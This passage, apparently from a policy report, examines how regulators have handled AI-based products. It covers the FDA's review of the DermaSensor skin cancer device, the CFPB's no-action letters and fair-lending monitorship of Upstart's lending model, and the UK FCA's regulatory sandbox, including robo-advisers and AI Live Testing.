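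Most of that information comes from the "Monitor" result. About 14 percent of all lesions in the trial were high-risk. The share was 17 percent among those the device flagged "Investigate Further", so that flag barely changed the odds. It was 3.4 percent among those marked "Monitor", a useful reduction, but fewer than one lesion in five got that result. The score helps separate the flagged lesions. High-risk lesions made up 61 percent of those scoring 10 but 3 percent of those scoring 2, about the same as for "Monitor".

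The device's negative results are less consistent than its positive ones. When physicians in a smaller study scanned 64 lesions repeatedly, positive results recurred about 95 percent of the time and negative ones only 46 percent. Scores from 1 to 8 also rarely came out the same twice. The FDA accepted this in light of the trial results and had the company disclose it in the labeling. Repeat scans of high-risk lesions agreed 97 percent of the time, which limits the danger, but whether a harmless lesion gets a "Monitor" result depends partly on chance.

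Three further studies tested whether doctors make better decisions with the device. In the first, 108 physicians assessed photographs of 50 lesions with and without the device's result. With it, their sensitivity rose from 82.0 to 91.4 percent, and their specificity fell from 44.2 to 32.4 percent. At the main trial's rate of high-risk lesions, those changes would mean about 13 more correct referrals and 100 more needless ones for every 1,000 lesions. Relying on the device alone would add more needless referrals for each additional correct one, which supports the FDA's argument that doctors would filter out some of its false alarms. But half of the photographs showed cancer, and doctors may behave differently with patients in person.

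Needless referrals could also make other patients wait longer to see a dermatologist. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, cite an average wait of 35 days. They also report that MelaFind, an earlier melanoma detector for dermatologists, had a specificity of about 10 percent, and that the resulting unnecessary biopsies were one reason it left the market.

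### The melanoma results

The overall sensitivity of 95.5 percent depends mostly on the two more common and less deadly cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma. The device caught 172 of those 176 lesions and 24 of the 29 melanomas, or 83 percent, with a confidence interval from 64 to 94 percent. It missed melanoma more often than the other cancers, although the FDA had tolerated false alarms mainly because of the danger of missing a melanoma.

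Doctors also miss many melanomas, so the device can still help. In the two photograph studies that concentrated on dark or melanoma-like lesions, seeing the device's result raised physicians' sensitivity for melanoma from 69 to 75 percent in the first and from 70 to 79 percent in the second. In the first study, the result led physicians in 248 cases to refer a cancer they had initially passed over, and in 49 cases to drop a correct referral. This is good evidence of a benefit, but physicians using the device still missed at least a fifth of the melanomas.

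The FDA has since set a sensitivity threshold for similar devices. Until 2026, melanoma devices for dermatologists were in class III and needed premarket approval, although their users have far more training than DermaSensor's. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) records the FDA's decision to move them into class II. The special controls require a sensitivity above 90 percent for lesions that are likely to spread, or a clinically justified alternative. These controls do not apply to DermaSensor, which would be a borderline case because it caught 37 of 41 melanomas and highly atypical moles (90.2 percent) in patients aged 40 and over.

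In 2022, most members of an outside panel advising the FDA thought the agency did not yet have enough information to write special controls for the dermatologists' devices. The FDA disagreed, but it added requirements in response to the panel. Makers must test the devices on different ages, skin types and parts of the body, and must collect data after the devices go on sale unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

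### Patients with darker skin

DermaSensor measures light, and the skin pigment melanin can interfere with the signal, so a result from pale skin may not hold for dark skin. The trial classified patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns and tans. Patients with types IV to VI, the darker half of the scale, made up 27 percent of the participants.

Although 276 of the 1,005 participants had skin types IV to VI, 97 percent of all participants described themselves as White. Of the 29 who did not, seven were Black. At least 247 of the people with types IV to VI must therefore have been White people whose skin tans easily. The software's training data covered darker skin even less. Types V and VI made up about 1 percent, and skin type was not recorded for a third.

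The trial included 12 melanomas or highly atypical moles in people with skin types IV to VI. The device caught 10 and the physicians caught eight, which the FDA described as "suggestive of a margin of safety". With so few cases, the device's true sensitivity in this group could be from about 52 to 98 percent. The result for type VI came from a single lesion.

The company reported a more reassuring comparison covering all three cancers. Sensitivity was 92 percent in skin types IV to VI and 96 percent in types I to III. The darker-skinned group had 48 cancers, enough to make a very large drop in accuracy unlikely, but most were not melanomas.

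Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so a trial with enough cases among them would have to be far larger or take years. Meanwhile, doctors would go without a device that seems to help most of their patients. As a compromise, the FDA authorized the device with a label warning doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer a patient with darker skin and a suspicious pigmented lesion. The FDA (2024) also required the company to test the device, once it was on the market, in groups that represent the US population, including those with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

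### The follow-up study

The company's registered follow-up study began in October 2024, nearly nine months after authorization. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists a planned enrollment of 396 people at two sites, in coastal towns in North Carolina and Florida. The company expects to finish collecting its main data in April 2027, more than three years after authorization, and to complete the study that September. The study was still recruiting in May 2026, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder, and no results have appeared.

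The study rightly compares how many melanomas physicians catch with and without the device's answer, but it may be too small to fill the gap in evidence on darker skin that prompted it. At the first trial's rates, 396 patients would include only about five melanomas or highly atypical moles in people with skin types IV to VI. The new study should include more because it accepts only lesions that look like melanoma. However, *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, the National Brain Tumor Society's copy of the registry entry, lists entry criteria that admit people "of any ethnic group" and set no minimum for darker skin. Unless the company deliberately recruits such patients, the FDA could receive a completed study and still not know how well the device works for them.

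### Recalls and late studies

DermaSensor's study is on its original schedule so far, but many such studies run late. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA order manufacturers to study certain devices after marketing. In April 2026, FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 22 active orders, with twelve marked "Delayed" and one "Noncompliant".

These orders cover devices of all kinds, from jaw implants to a robotic baby crib. Four concern software that adjusts insulin doses automatically, the closest match to the AI systems discussed here. Two of those studies were delayed. The list exaggerates how often studies fall behind because it leaves out completed studies, and a late study stays on it longer than one that finishes on time. Still, the list shows that a company can keep selling a device while its required study is overdue. DermaSensor is not on the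 list, so the public cannot use it to check whether the FDA considers the company's progress adequate.

Stanford Law School reports that recalls have affected about one in ten of the Breakthrough devices authorized so far, again counting all types. That share will probably rise, because more than half of these devices have been on the market for less than three years. A recall can be anything from a label correction to the removal of a dangerous product, so a recalled device was not necessarily unsafe.

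Nearly all the AI devices the FDA authorized in the spring of 2026 came through the 510(k) route. A device cleared this way may get its first real test on patients only after it is on sale, unless the special controls for its type require clinical data, as they do for retinal software.

Researchers who found limited evidence behind some Breakthrough devices want Congress to let the FDA require that a follow-up study start at the time of authorization, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They also want the agency to be able to withdraw a device's designation if the study fails to confirm a benefit. The FDA already has such powers over drugs that it reviews quickly, and has withdrawn about 15 percent of its breakthrough designations for drugs. Requiring an earlier start would help with devices like DermaSensor. Withdrawing a designation would help less, because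 its main benefit, a faster review, is over by the time a device is on sale, and a company would have more to fear from losing permission to sell.

### TEMPO

DermaSensor's maker had to produce most of its evidence before selling the device. The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets some companies provide devices to patients first and supply the evidence later. According to Akin's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Seeks to Expand Access to Chronic Disease Technologies*, a manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices. In return, the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs in real use and shares them with the agency.

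The TEMPO pilot covers digital devices for heart, kidney and metabolic disease, musculoskeletal conditions, and behavioral health. It is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare experiment that pays for chronic care according to patients' results. The FDA generally expects devices in ACCESS to be authorized already, as Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains, but TEMPO gives unauthorized devices a way to take part. Companies therefore have both a financial and a legal reason to join the pilot. They can also use its data to support a later application for authorization, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*.

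The FDA began accepting statements of interest in its digital health pilot on January 2, 2026, and announced the first participant on July 22 (FDA, 2026). The participant was Dexcom, an established maker of glucose monitors (Reuter, 2026). Choosing an experienced company limits the risk to patients, but it will reveal little about how the pilot works for a start-up with an unfamiliar AI product.

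Chronic diseases suit this approach better than cancer detection does. Clinics routinely measure blood pressure and blood sugar, so they may notice within months if a device makes either one worse. A missed cancer is much harder to spot. The DERM-SUCCESS researchers knew about the device's 10 misses only because they biopsied every lesion, including those it marked "Monitor". In ordinary practice, a doctor might leave such a lesion alone, and nobody would record an error until the cancer grew.

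Even for blood pressure, data from ordinary use can mislead. People often seek help when their readings are unusually high, and those readings tend to fall somewhat without any treatment. The FDA could credit the device with that improvement unless it compares participants with similar patients who don't use the device.

In September 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* described a similar approach to generative AI, in which products reach patients before their safety is proven. Average outcomes would be a poor safeguard under this approach, because a chatbot that helped thousands of people manage their blood pressure could improve the average while giving a few of them dangerous advice.

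## Upstart's lending model and the CFPB's no-action letter

In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter. It went to Upstart, a California company whose software decides who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. The CFPB asked Upstart to keep testing the model and reporting the results because no single test can establish whether a lending model discriminates, whereas the FDA could check DermaSensor's answers against biopsies. The arrangement lasted almost five years, until Upstart wanted to change the model sooner than the agency could review the changes.

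### Discrimination without intent

Upstart opened its lending platform in 2014. It argued that credit scores are a poor guide to people who have borrowed little, because scores depend heavily on the length of a person's credit history. Its model also considered an applicant's college, degree, and job. According to Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017), its typical borrower was about 28 years old and borrowed about $12,000.

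The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. A lender that uses one of these traits in a model, or a close stand-in for it, generally commits what lawyers call disparate treatment. As regulators applied the act when Upstart sought its letters, a lender could also break the law without meaning to, through disparate impact. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports by a civil rights law firm, sets out the test in three steps:

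1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, could another model meet that need with less harm to the group?

A model fails if the answer is no to the second question or yes to the third. College data can easily create a problem on the first question. American colleges differ greatly in racial makeup, so a model that charges graduates of certain colleges more may charge Black borrowers more on average, even if it doesn't use race as an input.

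Morgan Lewis' *CFPB's No-Action Letter Is Mostly a Positive Action* (2017) pointed out that a lender can usually detect a disparate impact only after it has made decisions about many applicants. Upstart was therefore free to operate but could not be sure that regulators would accept its results. It told the CFPB that this uncertainty had made it harder to raise money and had discouraged it from marketing its loans more widely.

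### A weak promise

The letter from the CFPB (2017) said that its staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the credit discrimination law. It covered one company's model for one kind of loan and lasted three years. It did not bind the CFPB, other agencies or the courts, so a borrower could still sue. The staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason. If Upstart had given inaccurate information or broken its commitments, they could also recommend action over past conduct. Venable's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter Addresses Alternative Data Underwriting* (2017) adds that such letters did not cover unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

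In return, Upstart promised to test the model regularly for discrimination and to notify the CFPB before allowing the model to use new variables. It also had to compare applicants' results with those from a model that used only conventional data, and to break down the differences by race, sex, age, income and education. A confidential compliance plan contained the details.

Upstart had already run one such comparison for its request. It calculated the annual rates that a random sample of its borrowers would have received under a conventional model. Those rates averaged 23.5 percent, compared with 16.7 percent under Upstart's model. But the sample favored Upstart's model because it left out applicants whom Upstart had rejected or who had turned down its offer. Among all applicants, the gap shrank from 6.8 percentage points to 5.6.

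Upstart's public request included no results by race. The company said its tests had found no unlawful disparate impact, but it submitted the evidence to the CFPB confidentially.

### The results the CFPB published

In August 2019 the CFPB released some of Upstart's findings in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than the conventional model, and its average rates on approved loans were 16 percent lower. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. With Upstart's model, applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to be approved, and applicants under 25 were 32 percent more likely.

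These figures came from simulations that Upstart ran itself, and the CFPB did not repeat them. No lender randomly assigned applicants to one model or the other. Upstart also built the conventional model, using its own approximation of the variables in a credit score and a few others, such as income and the number of recent credit inquiries. If real banks used better models than this one, the comparison exaggerated the benefit. Upstart partly addressed this by imitating the models of three large banks. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) said it had approved significantly more people than those models at the same loss rate, but it ran that comparison internally too.

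Upstart's model also used both nontraditional data and machine learning, while the conventional model used neither. The comparison therefore could not show how much of the gain came from the college data, the most legally risky part of the model. Machine learning applied to ordinary credit records might have produced much of it alone.

Even if every number was right, raising each group's approval rate by the same percentage does not close the gap between them. Suppose the conventional model approved 40 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. A 27 percent increase would raise those figures to about 51 and 38. Both groups would get more loans, but Black applicants would still be only about three-quarters as likely as white applicants to be approved.

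The CFPB's fair-lending comparison examined whether Upstart's model produced greater disparities than the conventional one, and Upstart reported none that needed further analysis under its plan. A new model can pass such a test if it is no worse than a conventional model that already disadvantages Black applicants. Upstart told US senators that traditional credit scores disproportionately place Black and Hispanic borrowers in the lowest bands.

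### Three graduates, three prices

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the model by requesting quotes for a $30,000 loan on Upstart's website and changing only the applicant's college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has a large Hispanic enrollment, would have paid $1,724 more than the NYU graduate.

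Upstart replied that the group had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which both the model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed. It attributed about half of the price differences to those changes. The group disputed this, but even Upstart's account left the other half unexplained. Quotes for a few hypothetical applicants can show that the choice of college affects the price, but not how the model treats Black borrowers in general.

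Upstart's answers to the senators included a likely reason. The company had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by the average test scores of incoming students, and more than 95 percent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. After talks with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to a single minority group ranked the same, on average, as other colleges.

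Upstart reported to the CFPB every quarter during this period, but it changed its use of college data under pressure from advocates and senators, who had far less access to the model than the CFPB did.

### The second letter

The CFPB issued a new letter on November 30, 2020, under a policy it had revised in 2019. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) lists the published terms, which gave Upstart more protection but also imposed more requirements.

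| | 2017 letter | 2020 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Staff had no present intention to recommend action | The CFPB would not act unless it first ended the letter |
| Law covered | Credit discrimination | Credit discrimination, and unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| Length | Three years | Three years |
| Notice to the CFPB | Before new variables became eligible for use | Before any significant change to the model |
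| Testing | Fair-lending tests and comparison with a conventional model | The same, plus tests of how accurately the model predicted for each group |
| Alternatives | No published requirement | Research into less discriminatory models |

Upstart also had to supply technical reports on each part of the model and track how its customers and the model's performance changed over time. The CFPB could inspect the software code used to carry out the monitoring plan, though most of the plan stayed confidential.

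The published terms did not require Upstart to adopt a less discriminatory model if its research found one. They set no limit on disparities and no deadline for the CFPB to review a change. The letters did not cap lending, whereas NHTSA's exemptions cap the number of vehicles. Upstart had arranged about 80,000 loans by the time it applied in 2017. In 2021 alone, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans, worth $11.8 billion.

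### An outside review

The day after the CFPB issued the second letter, Upstart and the two advocacy groups appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor worked with statisticians and data scientists and had access to the model and its data that the public lacked.

Relman Colfax first looked for variables that acted as close stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no good evidence of any. Some variables could predict that a borrower was 62 or older, but this did not seem to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The firm warned that its method examined variables one at a time and could miss stand-ins that the model created by combining them.

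The reviewers next tested for disparate impact. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know an applicant's race, so the reviewers had to rely on estimates, which are commonly based on a person's surname and address. They then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. For example, if Upstart approved 50 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.88. Any ratio below 0.90 that was unlikely to be due to chance triggered a search for a better model. This threshold was stricter than the 0.80 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

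The approval ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in data from 2021 and early 2022, after Upstart had changed how it used college data. Women were also less likely to be approved, but their ratio stayed above the threshold. Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search.

The gap between Black and white applicants is consistent with what Upstart had told the CFPB, because Relman Colfax compared the two groups under the same model, while the CFPB's comparison was between Upstart's model and a conventional one. The gap also did not prove that Upstart had broken the law. Relman Colfax said that such gaps are common in credit models, and the legal question depended on whether a workable alternative existed.

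### A less discriminatory model

The reviewers searched for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model by adjusting the model's settings and trying different combinations of variables. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two candidates.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
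| Loans accepted by borrowers | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart's model predicts both defaults and early repayment, since either can cost an investor money. Model 2 predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's model, so its extra approvals would probably not have left many more people with loans they couldn't repay. Model 4 would have helped Black applicants more, but it missed more of the borrowers who went on to default.

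Relman Colfax considered Model 2 a viable replacement for Upstart's model and rejected Model 4. Reasoning that nobody knows exactly how well any model will perform on future borrowers, it estimated a range within which Upstart's model was likely to perform, extending to 10 points of additional error. It treated any alternative inside that range as good enough.

Upstart objected that this would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate. It preferred to measure the difference between two models directly and calculate the uncertainty in that difference. Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate. Two models tested on the same borrowers are affected by the same economy and the same luck, so a small but real difference can show up even when each model's future performance is hard to predict. Relman Colfax's method would also, oddly, require a company with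 a more erratic model to accept worse alternatives.

But a real difference may be too small to matter. Upstart had tuned its model to minimize its chosen measure of error, so almost any alternative would do at least slightly worse on that measure. Relman Colfax warned that a company insisting on equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, however much testing it did. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the period used to develop them, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The experiment was imperfect because the reviewers had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

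The profit estimates are more directly relevant to the dispute than either statistical method. Upstart would have earned more in fees from Model 2, but the lenders and investors it depends on would have expected to earn 3.6 percent less. A court would have to decide whether approving more Black applicants justified that reduction. The estimate was rough because it assumed that Upstart's predictions were correct, and the reviewers had found signs that its model predicted too many defaults.

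Upstart never had to make that choice, because it updated its model before Relman Colfax finished its review. The firm could no longer recommend Model 2, so it asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. Upstart accepted most of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and testing before every update, but not the rule for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough. They were still deadlocked over that rule when the review ended in March 2024 (Relman Colfax, 2024). Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

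Upstart had proposed another remedy, a program offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants based on where they lived. Federal law permits such programs if they meet certain conditions. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse Upstart's proposal, and each partner bank could have chosen not to join.

### Eight weeks in 2022

According to the CFPB, Upstart notified the agency on April 13, 2022, of a large change to its model that would add many new variables. The CFPB said it needed time to evaluate them. Upstart then asked to end the no-action letter, and the CFPB did so on June 8, about 17 months early. In the order, which Banking Dive quotes, the CFPB said Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that would not be possible if the agency reviewed them properly.

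Eight weeks is a fairly ordinary wait. NHTSA told Zoox in its demonstration exemption to allow 45 days for an answer on changes to its robotaxi service, and the FDA took about six months to clear an update to IDx-DR. But lending conditions can shift quickly, and Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in about six years, along with many minor ones. Investors would lose money if the company kept using outdated predictions during a long review.

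The CFPB may also have felt little urgency to preserve the arrangement. A month earlier it had said that its no-action letters and sandbox "proved to be ineffective", and it soon ended a sandbox approval for Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports that 96 organizations and individuals had urged the agency to regulate such products as credit. This evidence does not show that the CFPB deliberately delayed Upstart's review.

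Upstart could leave the arrangement easily because it had never needed the letter to do business. Without it, the company was again exposed to CFPB enforcement, like any other lender, but it could change its model immediately. The CFPB lost its right under the letter to advance notice and regular test results, just as Upstart was making a large change. Upstart said it would keep testing every update for fairness before using it. Zoox could not have withdrawn as easily, because its vehicles could not legally carry paying passengers without an exemption.

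### Approving a model that keeps changing

The CFPB revived no-action letters in 2025, but that alone does not solve the problem that ended Upstart's letter. If the agency insists on examining each significant change to a model, a lender that retrains often will still make changes faster than the agency can examine them.

The agency could approve the tests instead of each version, as the FDA can do for planned changes to medical software. The lender could then release an update as soon as it passed, and the agency could check a sample of the results afterward. Relman Colfax similarly recommended that Upstart apply the firm's method to every new version.

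That only works if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as passing. Upstart complained in 2020 that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had not said which results would be unacceptable. More than three years later, Upstart, the advocacy groups and Relman Colfax jointly asked regulators for guidance on the same subject. The two no-action letters had protected Upstart from that uncertainty but had not told other lenders which results would be unacceptable.

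## The UK financial regulator's sandbox

Upstart had been arranging loans for about three years when the CFPB issued its first letter. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) often deals with a product much earlier. Firms can enter its regulatory sandbox, which opened in June 2016, before anyone knows how well their products work. To get in, a firm must present a credible plan for running the test and for protecting customers if something goes wrong. More than 95 other regulators have since copied the sandbox, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report.

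### What an applicant has to show

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely innovative, and benefit consumers. The firm must be ready to run a test and must need the sandbox to do it, for example because its product fits the existing rules badly or because full authorization would cost too much for a short trial. Under its guidance, the FCA looks less favorably on firms that lack the resources for the test, have weak safeguards, or could not compensate customers properly.

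None of these conditions requires proof that the product works. An earlier version, the FCA's *Sandbox eligibility criteria*, required only "a good prospect of identifiable benefit to consumers", along with a list of the risks to them and ways to reduce those risks. IDx, by contrast, had to finish a 900-person trial before it could sell its eye-disease software. The FCA's lower standard is reasonable because the sandbox exists to produce evidence, and the limits on each test protect customers in the meantime. But it also makes admission weak evidence of a product's quality.

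According to the FCA's *Theme 4* statistics, 59 percent of the applications it declined in the year to March 2026 did not show a need for support, and 58 percent were not innovative enough. Many failed on both counts. These were the two most common reasons for refusal, and neither concerns danger to customers.

The FCA has applied the "need" condition flexibly. Under its guidance, a dedicated supervisor or a large compliance department is a reason to refuse a firm, yet its *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms* list includes Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide.

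### A smaller version of the ordinary license

The FCA can issue waivers, guidance and no-enforcement letters, but the tool it used most in the sandbox's first year was restricted authorization, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Restricted authorization lets a start-up carry out a regulated activity, but only on the scale described in its test plan. The firm must still meet the FCA's conditions for authorization, which the FCA applies in proportion to the test. Most start-ups in the sandbox therefore received a limited license rather than an exemption.

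Several start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance but could not meet even the initial requirements for becoming an insurer. They could instead act as intermediaries and let an established insurer carry the risk.

Early tests ran in two six-month periods a year. The FCA assigned each firm a case officer to help design the test and required the firm to file a final report. Each test plan set its own cap on the number of customers. Every firm also needed an exit plan so that it could stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

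The FCA added other safeguards to suit the product. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of the home's value, interest-free. On a £300,000 home, the loan would be £285,000, so a few failed sales could have ruined a start-up. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover its promises. In many tests of money transfers that used digital currencies, the FCA required firms to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

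These safeguards work well when a loss is obvious and money can repair it. They are less useful against bad financial advice, which a customer may not recognize for decades.

### Two automated advisers

A robo-adviser is software that recommends how a customer should save or invest. The main danger is unsuitable advice, such as telling someone who will soon need their savings to put them into volatile shares. In most of the early tests, the FCA had qualified human advisers check what the software recommended. One firm had an experienced adviser present when the customer received the advice, ready to correct it. Another sent its report to the customer automatically, with a warning not to act until a second message confirmed that an adviser had checked the advice and found it suitable. The second design let the firm test the whole automated process without exposing customers to its mistakes.

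Count Finance, a start-up, has gone through a more recent version of this process. Its app connects to customers' bank accounts, asks about their finances, and advises them on budgeting, saving, investing and tax. The app follows fixed rules rather than machine learning. The company's co-founder, Laura Cornely, argued that regulated advice has to be consistent and explainable.

In an interview with Hunter in *Mind the advice gap*, Cornely said the FCA was skeptical at first. It took Count 13 or 14 months to reach live testing with customers. The company ran more than 100,000 back-tests, which apply the software's rules to past data. During the live test, its compliance staff reviewed every recommendation and an outside party verified it. Count also sent the FCA monthly figures and sample cases.

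Cornely reported a success rate of 100 percent so far, but not how many recommendations that covered. Even if reviewers had checked 300 recommendations and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Success also depended on a reviewer's judgment that the advice was suitable, which is a less firm standard than the biopsies in DermaSensor's trial.

The human checks are also expensive relative to Count's fees. Its basic plan costs £1.99 a month plus 0.25 percent of the money it manages, so a customer with £10,000 invested would pay about £49 a year, which leaves little to pay a qualified person to review each plan. Count will probably have to cut back on the checks as it grows, so the most useful finding from the test would be how often reviewers had to correct the software. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* report describes the test as covering the algorithm's performance,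 internal controls and reporting, but gives no error rate that Count has to meet.

Count was still in the sandbox in June 2026, when *Count launches UK Stocks & Shares ISAs with Alpaca* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that Count had begun offering tax-free investment accounts. Customers had committed more than £10 million to be managed under its advice.

An earlier robo-adviser, Multiply, came through the sandbox and won FCA approval in 2019, according to DIY Investor's *Financial wellness* (2019). Portfolio Adviser reported that the company had to test its technology for 18 months to show that it could handle complicated circumstances and give suitable recommendations. Multiply's *How we generated over 250,000 digital advice recommendations (and you can too)* reports more than 250,000 recommendations over the next three years. This figure shows that people used the service, but not whether the advice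 was right for them.

Multiply described itself in 2019 as the first company with FCA approval to automate the full advice process. Count now believes it is Britain's first fully automated regulated adviser. The services may differ enough to justify both claims, but the overlap shows how hard it is to judge "genuine innovation".

### Who gets in and who finishes

Figures that the FCA (2026) released after a freedom of information request show how much harder it has become to get in.

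| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven groups, 2016–2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the seventh group, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January–December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024–March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025–March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA replaced fixed groups with year-round applications in 2021. It cautions that the most recent share of applications accepted could rise, because some may still be awaiting a decision. Applications nearly tripled in the last year shown, while the number of firms accepted barely changed. The FCA now gives priority to firms that can start testing with live customers and apply for authorization within three months.

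Three-quarters of the firms in the first group completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those that finished were moving toward a wider launch. Later groups seem to have done worse. By the end of 2023, only 36 percent of the retail lending firms the FCA had accepted had tested their product at all. The share was 25 percent for firms putting investment funds on digital ledgers and 67 percent for those trying to widen access to financial services.

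Nine firms in the first two groups never started testing, for reasons such as failing to secure a partner, so a firm that never tested had not necessarily failed a safety check. Some banks refused to open accounts for sandbox firms, particularly those using digital ledgers, forcing some of these firms to change their plans.

A sandbox also has to offer firms enough to be worth joining. Arizona opened the first US state sandbox in 2018, but few firms joined. The state could relax its own licensing rules, but participants still had to obey federal law and meet other states' requirements before serving customers in those states. The FCA, by contrast, authorizes firms for the whole United Kingdom, so a successful test can lead directly to a national market.

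### Investors' response

One of the FCA's aims was to help new firms raise money. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, examined whether the sandbox did so, using investment records from 2014 to mid-2019. Among 56 smaller firms that entered the sandbox at different times, they first compared those already in it with those yet to enter. They then matched 54 of these firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other respects.

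Both comparisons produced almost the same results. Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, which the researchers estimated at roughly $700,000 for an average deal. The chance that a firm would raise money in a given quarter rose by about half, or about 3 percentage points from an average of 6 percent.

The two results seem inconsistent, because firms that raised money 50 percent more often, in deals of the same size, would raise 50 percent more in total, not 15. The way the study measured capital probably explains the difference. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect using other statistical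 methods, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the figure of 15 percent.

It is also uncertain how much of the increase in funding the sandbox caused. The FCA picks firms that look innovative, and investors may like the same firms for the same reasons. Matching firms on age and location cannot remove that problem. Comparing earlier and later sandbox entrants deals with it better, because the FCA chose both groups and the earlier entrants had not been raising unusual amounts beforehand. But firms may apply when they are nearly ready to launch, which is also when they most need money, so some of the increase might have come then even without the sandbox.

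The pattern of results suggests that the sandbox itself helped. The effect was largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and the share of foreign investors rose after entry. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law benefited less, perhaps because they needed the FCA's guidance less. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

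### Effects on customers

Neither funding nor survival shows whether customers were better off, because a company can attract investors for years while giving bad pension advice, and a safe product may fail because nobody wants it. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too soon to measure the effect on consumers.

In one test described in the FCA's 2017 review, customers of a large firm who used a savings tool saved significantly more than comparable customers. In another, a firm sent money to South Africa at a better rate than every competitor it checked. The FCA reported that all the tests had followed its standard safeguards. Only one firm had used its exit plan, and it did so because too few customers signed up.

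However, the FCA chose these examples itself, and the review gives no figures for complaints, losses or compensation. A firm can follow every safeguard and still give poor advice. Keeping the tests small limits the damage but also makes rare problems harder to find. If a fault affected one customer in 1,000, a test with 500 customers would have a 61 percent chance of missing it.

Failed businesses can hurt customers too, especially if they hold people's money. More than a fifth of the financial start-ups in the sandbox had collapsed when eMarketer published *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*. That is not a high rate for start-ups, and the exit plans should have reduced the harm, but there are no public figures on how those firms' customers fared.

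### AI Live Testing

In 2025 the FCA started a separate program for AI, called AI Live Testing. The first participants, according to the FCA, were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. They began work that October. The FCA had planned for two groups of about five to ten firms each, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

Eight firms joined the second group in April 2026. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group, Palindrome and UBS. Lloyds took part twice because it owns Scottish Widows. The firms' systems range from small language models to AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own.

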